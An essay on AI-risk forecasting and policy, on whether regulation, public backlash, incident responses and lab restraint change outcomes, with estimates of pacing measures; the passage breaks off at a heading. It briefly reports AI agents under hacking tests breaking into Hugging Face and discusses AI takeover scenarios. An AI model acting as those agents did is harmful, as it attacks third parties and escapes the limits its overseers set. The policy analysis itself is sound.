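In the table, "failing" means the response is present but doesn't change the outcome, and "effective" means it changes the outcome. A dash means the response has no clear part in the scenario's explanation of the outcome. The three British scenarios leave out action by the UK government, so their entries refer to what everyone else does. The entry for Barnett and Scher follows the charitable reading.

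| Scenario | Regulation | Public backlash | Reactions to incidents | Laboratory restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's takeover story | Absent | Absent | Failing | Absent |
| Karnofsky's story of stumbling into catastrophe | Absent | Absent | Failing | Absent |
| *AI Futures Model* | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| UK: Slow Burn | Effective | Effective | – | – |
| UK: Augmented Growth | Effective | – | Effective | – |
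| UK: Take-Off | Failing | Failing | – | Failing |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Failing | Failing | Failing | Failing |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Effective | Effective | Effective | Effective |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Effective | – | – | – |
| *AI 2040*, Plan D | Failing | – | – | – |
| Barnett and Scher's default | Failing | – | – | – |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Effective | – | Effective | – |

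## Whether governments, publics and laboratories respond, and whether it is enough

Some readers find *AI 2027* too gloomy about Congress, and others find it too generous. They disagree about how people behave when they can see a disaster coming. Stefan Schubert argued more generally in 2016 that forecasters often predict disasters that people would prevent, an error known as sleepwalk bias.

### Do people sleepwalk into disasters?

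Schubert's examples include Karl Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing to head off a revolution, and various forecasts that the world would run out of resources. The year 2000 computer bug is probably the clearest case. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent the late 1990s repairing them, and very little broke on 1 January 2000. Someone who had studied only the code could have identified the fault correctly and still been wrong to predict chaos, because they had not accounted for the repairs.

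Schubert suggests two reasons why predictions leave out people's responses. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to change it. People also drop "unless we act" from their warnings, sometimes because an unconditional prediction is more alarming, and the warnings then look far too pessimistic when someone later checks them as forecasts.

Schubert argues only that the bias is one reason to be somewhat less worried about existential risk, and that there may be stronger reasons to be more worried. Schubert doesn't claim that people always act in time. People who study such risks for a living may already have corrected for the bias, or corrected too much. Schubert also thinks it would be dangerous to relax because of the argument.

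Readers objected that lists of averted disasters are easy to make and prove little. People foresaw the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries, but both happened anyway. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but after several close calls and a Soviet collapse that surprised almost everyone, so it is a poor example of people foreseeing a danger and avoiding it. Some of the disasters on such lists might not have happened even without action. This may be true even of the year 2000 bug, because countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. A fair test would need a representative sample of warnings, recorded before anyone knew the outcomes, and that is hard to collect.

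Schubert argues that people are more likely to sleepwalk into disaster if they can't see the danger in time, or if they see it but can't act on it. He suspects that forecasters don't distinguish enough between these cases and easier ones. The year 2000 bug was easy on both counts, because everyone knew the date and a bank that fixed its own software protected itself from its own faults whatever other banks did. Nobody knows when AI will become dangerous, and a company that holds back gets no protection from a competitor that doesn't.

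### Regulation by default, and regulation in time

Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) made a similar argument about AI in particular. Barnett saw clear signs against the assumption, common to many stories about AI risk, that society will notice the danger too late or do little about it. Barnett cited President Biden's executive order on AI safety, then two days old, as an example. Barnett expected society to give AI "something approaching both the attention and diligence it deserves", but didn't think this was a reason to sit back. One reader blamed this assumption on the libertarian politics of the Bay Area, where people who worry about AI tend to assume that governments won't do anything.

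Barnett's case rests largely on precedent. Governments regulate nuclear power and human cloning tightly, and engineers often refuse such work for fear of a public backlash. Advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories, which governments could easily control. In 2020 governments told more than half the world's people to stay at home, and a limit on chip production seems modest by comparison. A critic replied that the pandemic response faded quickly, and that people play down each new thing AI can do, so they may not become alarmed until it is too late. Barnett guessed that rules on manufacturing tend to last longer than lockdowns.

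If regulation delays advanced AI by, say, 20 years, forecasts that assumed no slowdown will have left out one of the largest influences on when it arrives. Barnett accepts such forecasts as long as they state that assumption.

Barnett also allowed that the world might act aggressively against AI risk but barely reduce the chance of extinction because the rules were badly designed. Making AI safe could also be so hard that no normal amount of regulation would be enough. Barnett saw no strong evidence for this, and a reader replied that there was no strong evidence against it either. Barnett's claim is therefore mainly that people will respond, and it leaves plenty of room for doubt about the results.

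Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten, though not in reply to Barnett, that even a nimble and competent government would struggle to keep up if the world went from basically normal to wholly controlled by a superintelligence within a year or two. Barnett's precedents don't resolve this problem, because governments have had decades to develop their rules on nuclear power. The pandemic is a better precedent for speed, but infections and deaths made that danger visible every day.

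In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point at which humans could no longer stop a hostile AI. If the US government wanted a pause today and opened negotiations, he would put the chance of success at 15%. His 40% estimate is higher because he allows for future disasters, growing public alarm and a change of government.

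A 40% chance of a pause barely changes his estimate of the overall risk, which was 20% before he considered a pause realistic and is still about 20%. If a pause removed the danger entirely, the estimate would fall to 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. But a pause is more likely in futures that are already safer, where AI develops slowly and gives plenty of warning, so it would often happen where it is least needed. He also thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, though it would help safety research a little.

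Safety work inside companies changes his estimates much more. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs able to defeat humanity would want to eliminate it, given the effort companies make now. He would raise that to 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. These are one blogger's guesses, and he describes several of them that way himself, but they show how someone can consider a strong government response fairly likely and still expect it to change little.

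### The laws so far

Biden's executive order, Barnett's main piece of evidence, lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration also rescinded a Biden framework that would have capped exports of computing power to most countries. In the same year, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI without passing a federal law to replace the state rules, and the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

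Some US states have passed laws regulating large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

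The European Union's AI Act has applied to the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, since August 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of new models above fixed thresholds like this will rise by a larger number each year until 2028. The law will therefore cover more models over time without amendment. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

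Barnett was therefore right that governments would regulate, at least in these places, but it is much less clear that the laws have changed what companies build. Publishing a safety framework doesn't slow a training run, and the largest developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer the law covers. The laws may matter more through their reporting requirements, because an incident that a company has to report can alarm voters and legislators who would otherwise never have heard of it.

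Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models, is asking for more regulation, which is one sign that current law falls short. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal legislation based on five principles, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast companies may use AI to improve AI. Amodei would also let the government block a company from releasing a model, or even from training it, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Congress could pass a weaker version or nothing.

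Two of the disputes over such a bill concern what would happen to existing rules. Amodei wants a federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas and to leave companies liable for harm they cause by carelessness, and Mowshowitz (2026) approves of this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A federal law that overrode state laws could leave the country with weaker rules than before.

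The White House has moved both toward and away from intervention. Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord on superintelligence that encourages AI companies to admit outside evaluators. A forecaster who extended the federal trend of early 2025 would have predicted neither. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI down fairly soon, because either the speed of progress or a run of accidents will frighten them. He worries that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a better one by then.

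### Public backlash

Unease about AI was widespread before most of these laws passed. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. But politicians can go years without acting on such concern if voters care more about prices or immigration.

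Opposition to data centers has had more tangible results. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay by March 2025. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors, who can misjudge politics but have money at stake, were worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow construction.

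Many of these campaigners against data centers object to higher electricity bills, noise or water use, and may have no opinion about superintelligence. Their campaigns still belong in the expected course of events, because blocking a data center can reduce the computing power available to train models, whatever the campaigners' reasons. The national effect is harder to judge, because a company that loses a site in one county can often build in another. Adding up blocked projects therefore overstates how much computing power the campaigns have prevented.

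On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). A victory would be the strongest response to AI risk so far. But the case was only three weeks old in early December, and using consumer protection law to halt a line of research is ambitious.

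### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated in August, and on 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot".

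Alexander uses that term for something much bigger, a disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 frightened them about terrorism, or as much as COVID frightened them in March 2020. He gives a 50% chance of one before the point of no return. The Hugging Face break-in led to an investigation and a lawsuit, a far smaller response than either of those events produced. A clumsy AI may never control anything important enough to cause a frightening disaster, while a more capable one may wait to act until nobody can stop it. Alexander therefore considers it quite possible that no clearer warning will come.

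California's suit could still make developers more careful, since a large penalty would give them a financial reason to contain their agents. Mowshowitz calls liability a vital tool but says it isn't enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned. A company can pay damages for a break-in, but not for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Later events that look like reactions to the break-in may have had other causes. Towards the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The break-in may have encouraged some people to sign, but the fact that both happened in July doesn't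 show that it did. When Anthropic delayed a training run that autumn, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay in September, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on his follow-up essay on 30 November. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.) The company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft.

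So a leading laboratory did restrain itself, which Cotra's racing-forward assumption had ruled out. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

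Modellers get a figure like this by running many simulations with and without the delay, comparing the dates on which AI reaches some dangerous level, and reporting the median result. In this baseline, Anthropic starts training in November and everything else stays the same.

The six-week delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days, mainly because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep looking for better ways to train AI, and when the delayed run starts in January, it can use whatever they have found. The company does lose the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the delay. If the new model would have made research 5% faster (an invented figure), the company would lose about two days of research over the six weeks (42 × 0.05).

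The company also misses six weeks of training, but this matters less as time passes. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* describes a different model, in which the capability of a company's best AI depends on its effective training compute, E. This is a running total that grows at the rate

dE/dt = (training operations per year) × (software efficiency)

Suppose the right-hand side grows tenfold a year, which is again an invented figure. A year later, the missing six weeks would have contributed only about 3% of the total, and the company could recover the loss in about five days. After two years, it could do so in about half a day. A delay in a fast-growing process therefore matters much less than its length suggests, unless the growth stops too.

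Measures that restrict the research itself do more. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Several people have estimated what such rules would achieve if they stayed in force while AI was taking over AI research.

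| Measure | Estimate by | What it postpones | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
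| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| At most 15% of computing power for research on capabilities | Larsen and Dean | The intelligence explosion | about 1 year |

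Estimates of how much waiting periods would delay AI progress broadly agree, but they aren't independent. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI speeds up AI development. A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies to every generation of models and the delays add up. The total delay is still smaller than one might hope because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

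Gould and Bostock compare their result with Amodei's own claim in September that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. None of the waiting periods would add nearly that much time. A cap on computing power might add a year, but Larsen and Dean (2026), who propose the cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think even this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up something more durable. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, since the cap slows research at once and the waiting period has longer-lasting benefits.

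Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. The comparison is unfair to the pretraining delay in one respect, because Anthropic presents that delay mainly as time to improve security and alignment. If thieves would have stolen the model's weights in December and now can't, the delay has reduced the danger without moving any date. Estimates of lost days leave out such benefits. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

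Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why one company can't do much more by itself. If a company slows down alone, the most time it can gain for safety without falling behind is the length of its lead. With a three-month lead, a six-week delay uses up half. Because the race is close, the delay is a large sacrifice for Anthropic but of little use to everyone else, so Amodei and Lifland can both be right about its size.

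A single company's restraint could matter more if others copied it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says recruits often choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, and rivals become interested in it when they learn why they lost the candidate. Mowshowitz replies that a company has to stay near the front for this to work, so it also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. There is some interest in restraint at OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until people can understand and monitor AI better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such limits would help, but less than other measures, partly because companies could game them.

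Carlsmith gives an example in which an agreement between rival countries not to rush to build superintelligence could hold, contrary to the common assumption that each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. In the example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country lowers the risk from 60% to 50% by racing. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and few gains would justify that. Each country's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so a confident forecast that everyone will race can help cause the race. Carlsmith warns that the example fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, and is more hopeful about restraint within a country than between countries.

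Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Both agree that Anthropic has responded, but they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, so the length of a slowdown can't settle whether the response is enough.

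### What METR's trend can show

On 20 November, ten days before Amodei's announcement, METR published new measurements of AI's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon on a set of mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. The best public models now reach about 27 hours.

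METR's time horizon trend describes work that someone can check, and progress on judgement is harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that errors in the human task times could shift the exact horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

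The doubling time has been so steady that the laws, protests, lawsuits and promises up to November 2026 clearly hadn't come close to halting progress on these tasks. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, so the trend doesn't show any slowdown either. California's law did not cripple American AI development in its first year.

The responses may still have had an effect. METR can measure only the world in which they happened, just as climate researchers can measure only the emissions of a world with climate policy. Suppose that without the responses the horizon would have doubled every 3.4 months, 0.2 months faster than it did. After a year, it would be about 15% longer than it was with them. But a gap of 0.2 months in the doubling time is smaller than the changes ErnestScribbler got by analysing the same data in different ways.

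Smaller responses would be even harder to detect. If every AI company stopped all work for six weeks, horizons would be about 23% lower, or roughly 21 hours instead of 27. That difference might be detectable, or it might look like an ordinary gap between releases. A delay of two and a half days would shorten a 27-hour horizon by about 25 minutes. METR's November figures can't reflect Anthropic's delay anyway, because the postponed model doesn't exist yet.

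The trend also covers only public models. If companies stopped releasing their best systems, the public trend would flatten even if research inside the companies continued at the same pace. Many responses also aren't meant to slow AI down. Incident reports, audits and better security could make AI safer while horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months. The trend is therefore a poor test of such measures, though it does show how little time they have to take effect.

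To estimate what would have happened otherwise, researchers need a theory of what causes progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers one in which the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of computing power. If opposition to data centers halved the growth of computing power, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2 months, and horizons would grow about threefold in a year instead of tenfold. The theory assumes that AI cannot keep improving its own software at an accelerating rate without more computing power. Someone who thinks it can would expect the same opposition to slow progress much less.

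Researchers disagree about what is speeding up AI development, even at a single company. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, November 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a reason to buy more computing power to test them, and some of the acceleration comes from that extra power.

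Tadepalli illustrates this with a formula in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. If AI doubles the amount of research labour and the company also doubles its computing power, progress doubles. If a law froze computing power, progress would rise by only about 46%. On this view, limits on computing power would slow AI research considerably, even if companies could use AI freely in that research. Outsiders would struggle to settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

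## How the choice of baseline shapes arguments for urgency

Most people who warn about advanced AI want somebody to act soon. Their argument usually has this form:

1. The default course ends in catastrophe.
2. Only action beyond the default can prevent it.
3. Such action works best if people begin it now.
4. So people should act now.

The word "default" has to mean the same thing in the first two lines of the argument. If it means the no-intervention baseline, the first line is fairly easy to defend because it needs no forecast of politics. But "action beyond the default" then includes everything that governments, companies and voters were going to do anyway. The argument therefore shows that somebody has to act, but not that anybody has to do more than they would have done.

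If "default" means the expected course, including the responses people are likely to make, then a campaigner who wants more than those responses can use it as the baseline. But the claim that the default ends badly is then much harder to defend, because the campaigner has to argue that all the likely responses will fail.

An argument is invalid if it uses the no-intervention baseline to establish the catastrophe but then uses the expected course to call for extra effort. Each premise can be true in its own sense while the conclusion is false. For example, a burning house will burn down if nobody does anything, and only action can save it, the sooner the better. It doesn't follow that a passer-by should run for a bucket, because two fire engines may be turning into the street. The passer-by needs to know whether they are coming and whether they carry enough water.

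### How much a campaign adds

Suppose again that the chance of a catastrophe is 60% if nobody responds and 20% if people do, and that the odds of a response are even. The overall risk is 40%. Now a campaign raises the chance of a response from 50% to 60%, and the overall risk becomes

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36

The campaign has lowered the risk by 4 percentage points. The gap between no response and a certain one is 40 points, so a campaigner who quotes that figure claims ten times too much. In general,

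reduction in risk = rise in the chance of a response × (risk without a response − risk with one)

which here is 0.1 × 0.4.

A campaign can also improve the response instead of making it more likely. If it lowers the risk given a response from 20% to 12%, the overall risk again falls to 36%. If the chance of a response were already 90%, the same improvement would reduce the overall risk by 7.2 points, while making the response certain would reduce it by only 4. People who are confident that governments will act should therefore put more effort into improving the response than into making it more likely.

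Nobody can directly measure an effect like the 10-point rise in the example. Researchers can sometimes calculate a narrower effect, as Lifland did when he estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. But that estimate leaves out how other people react. Lifland and his colleagues want a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious. If a pause made a treaty even slightly more likely, that could matter more than a delay of two or three days.

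### Why a small difference may still justify great effort

If the catastrophe is human extinction, lowering its probability by four percentage points would save an expected 320 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive. A campaign a hundredth as effective would still save an expected 3.2 million, and few other causes could save as many.

But the smaller the effect, the harder it is to know whether the campaign helps. Suppose it has a 60% chance of raising the probability of a response by 10 percentage points and a 40% chance of annoying people and lowering it by 10. On average, the risk falls by only 0.8 percentage points. If the two chances were swapped, the risk would rise by the same amount.

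A response may also come too late unless somebody has prepared for it. Barnett and Scher want countries to build an "Off Switch", the means to halt AI development, before they agree whether to use it. They think this should be uncontroversial, since even people who oppose a halt now might want one later. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that equipment to let rival countries check what is happening in each other's data centers would take one or two years to prepare. He also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and that the future belongs to whoever has a plan ready. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the July letter from AI company staff, Mowshowitz warns that without groundwork, coordination will come too late or by much worse means.

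Someone can argue for urgency while accepting that governments will probably respond. If preparation cuts the risk that remains after a response from 20% to 10%, the overall risk falls from 40% to 35%, even if preparation doesn't make a response more likely.

The forecast of a response may depend on people heeding warnings. Suppose that without any warnings the chance of a response would be 20% instead of 50%. The overall risk would be 52% instead of 40%, so all the warnings together lower it by 12 points. A listener who relaxes because a response is likely is relying on others to heed the warnings, like a parent who skips a child's measles vaccine because measles is rare when it is rare because other parents vaccinate. That reduction in risk is a good reason to keep warning people, but it doesn't show that they need more warnings than they already get.

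### Why begin now?

The case for acting at once needs its own support, because some measures work better later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks current models are an almost endless source of insight, and that researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. If he is right, a slowdown to prevent the same danger was premature in 2023 but urgent three years later.

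Preparation is different, because time lost by waiting can't be recovered. Suppose a system for verifying a treaty takes two years to build, and governments are equally likely to need it in any of the next ten years. If engineers start now, there is a 20% chance that governments will need the system before it is finished. Starting a year later raises that chance to 30%.

Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and some people treat that as a reason to hurry. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, recommends that humanity react soon because it isn't clear how much more warning there will be. Amodei, who is more specific, worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with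 a lasting network of hijacked computers. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful "without the necessary guardrails". This second forecast is conditional, so its urgency depends partly on whether others are already building those guardrails.

### Why a prediction can persuade better than a warning

People who hear "if nobody acts, there will be a disaster" know that somebody will probably act, so they may feel no need to do anything themselves. Schubert argued that a prediction of disaster moves people more, because it means that disaster is likely even after everyone's probable efforts.

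Arguing for urgency tempts authors to present a warning as a prediction, even if they expect people to respond. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists hesitate to publish forecasts that account for society's adaptation, because such forecasts might calm the worries that drive people to adapt. The essay offers this as a reason scientists often sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers.

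Authors can also omit the condition unintentionally. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This condition rules out effective regulation but not voluntary restraint by the companies. They mention it once in the abstract, then report a median of 70% for "existential risk from advanced AI" without repeating it.

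In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered almost the same question without the condition, and their median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the condition may have raised their figure. Their respondents had also chosen to attend a talk on human extinction, and AI had improved a great deal since 2023, so the condition probably explains only part of the gap. Asking each half of the audience a different version of the question would have shown how much the condition mattered.

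Readers sometimes treat a prediction as a warning. *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025), a report from Future of Being Human at Arizona State University, describes *AI 2027* as "a plausible warning", although Kokotajlo and his colleagues were trying to predict what would happen. Reading the scenario as a warning makes it easier to accept, but lets readers avoid deciding whether its politics are realistic.

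Schubert's claim about persuasion is plausible, but he didn't test it. The available experiments measure whether warnings persuade people, but don't compare warnings with predictions. At the Harvard event, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read texts on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to be sure that the texts had any effect. Newcomers seem easier to persuade than experts, who have usually heard the arguments before.

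Making a danger feel real also doesn't guarantee support for doing something about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which participants and an AI system together created personal stories about distant risks unrelated to AI. These stories made the risks feel closer than an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Their effect on policy views was much less consistent, at 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite cybersecurity.

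### Three calls for urgency

Thomas Larsen argued for an agreement to slow AI down by telling Axios that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo". His argument is valid if he shares the view of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, who said it was worth recommending what would be good even if "your audience is probably not going to listen". In that case, they expect the race to continue, and a slowdown would require governments to do more than they expect. Otherwise, a listener could object that governments may agree to a slowdown anyway.

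Their pessimism about politics also makes the argument less encouraging. If governments are unlikely to act without a campaign, the campaign isn't redundant, but it is also less likely to succeed. Suppose the campaign raises the chance of an agreement from 5% to 7%. With the same invented risks as before, the overall risk falls by 0.8 percentage points. That may still be worth a great deal of work, but the phrase "scary status quo" doesn't indicate how large the gain is.

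Barnett and Scher's call for humanity to take a different path is also valid if their "default" covers every government response short of a halt. They use the word more narrowly in their table of scenarios, where it refers to light regulation, but elsewhere they also apply their warning to the most likely variations on the current trajectory, including a US national project.

On that reading, the extra action Barnett and Scher want is a halt, which they don't think has enough support yet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues later proposed terms for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their terms would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI. The danger ratings still come from Barnett and Scher's own judgement, and anyone who thinks a national project could be reasonably safe will reject the conclusion.

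Alexander makes his baseline unusually explicit. He describes the choice as "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033 vs. cancer cures in 2035", not as a slowdown versus business as usual with a few impressive inventions. He concedes that if AI is only on track to produce a few such inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. The baseline matters to his argument because he also thinks that holding back technology has historically been one of the worst possible bets. If AI would otherwise bring ordinary progress, people would lose decades of better medicine and higher incomes to a slowdown, but even the slow path is faster than anything they are used to if AI would otherwise transform the world within a few years.

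But his slogan compares one of the worst results of racing with one of the best results of slowing down. Alexander estimates the overall risk at about 20%, so he thinks a path without a slowdown probably doesn't end in nanobots. The cures come from Plan A, which assumes that America makes only good choices. A fair comparison would cover the full range of outcomes on each path, including a slowdown that fails.

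Later in the post, Alexander asks opponents of Plan A what they expect the government to do once a crisis is obvious, and whether that would serve their interests better. Comparing the plan with the expected course of events is a much better test of it.

### When the baseline is steady benefit

Arguments against urgency also rest on baselines. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analysed one text from each of three camps in the AI debate. For the optimists they chose a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, which presents technology and free markets as a reliable route to prosperity and regulation as an obstacle. Like the argument for urgency, the manifesto's argument starts from where the default course leads, but it predicts abundance that only interference can spoil and concludes that governments should stay out.

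Here too, "default" means a world without special action, which differs from what will probably happen. If AI causes a serious accident, frightened voters may demand much stricter rules than anyone proposes today. An optimist who wants AI's benefits therefore has a reason to support measures that prevent accidents.

The historical case for optimism also mixes two baselines. New technologies have mostly made people better off, but people were responding to the dangers at the same time. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and regulators enforced what they had learned. Anyone who projects this record forward to argue against regulation is relying on a trend that already includes the effects of regulation.

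Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a very different argument for accepting risk. He writes that life without superintelligence isn't safe for people alive today, because they will grow old and die. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. As a crude illustration with invented numbers, suppose people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,000 if it were launched and didn't kill them. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone were below 96%.

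Some arguments for urgency compare launching superintelligence with never having it, but most people who want to slow down would launch it later. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. On this crude count, waiting a year saves more people than it loses if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom's models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allow for progress in safety, so the disagreement is largely about how much safer each year of waiting would make AI. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and notes that a full answer would have to include other important factors.

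### Claims that nobody can stop the race

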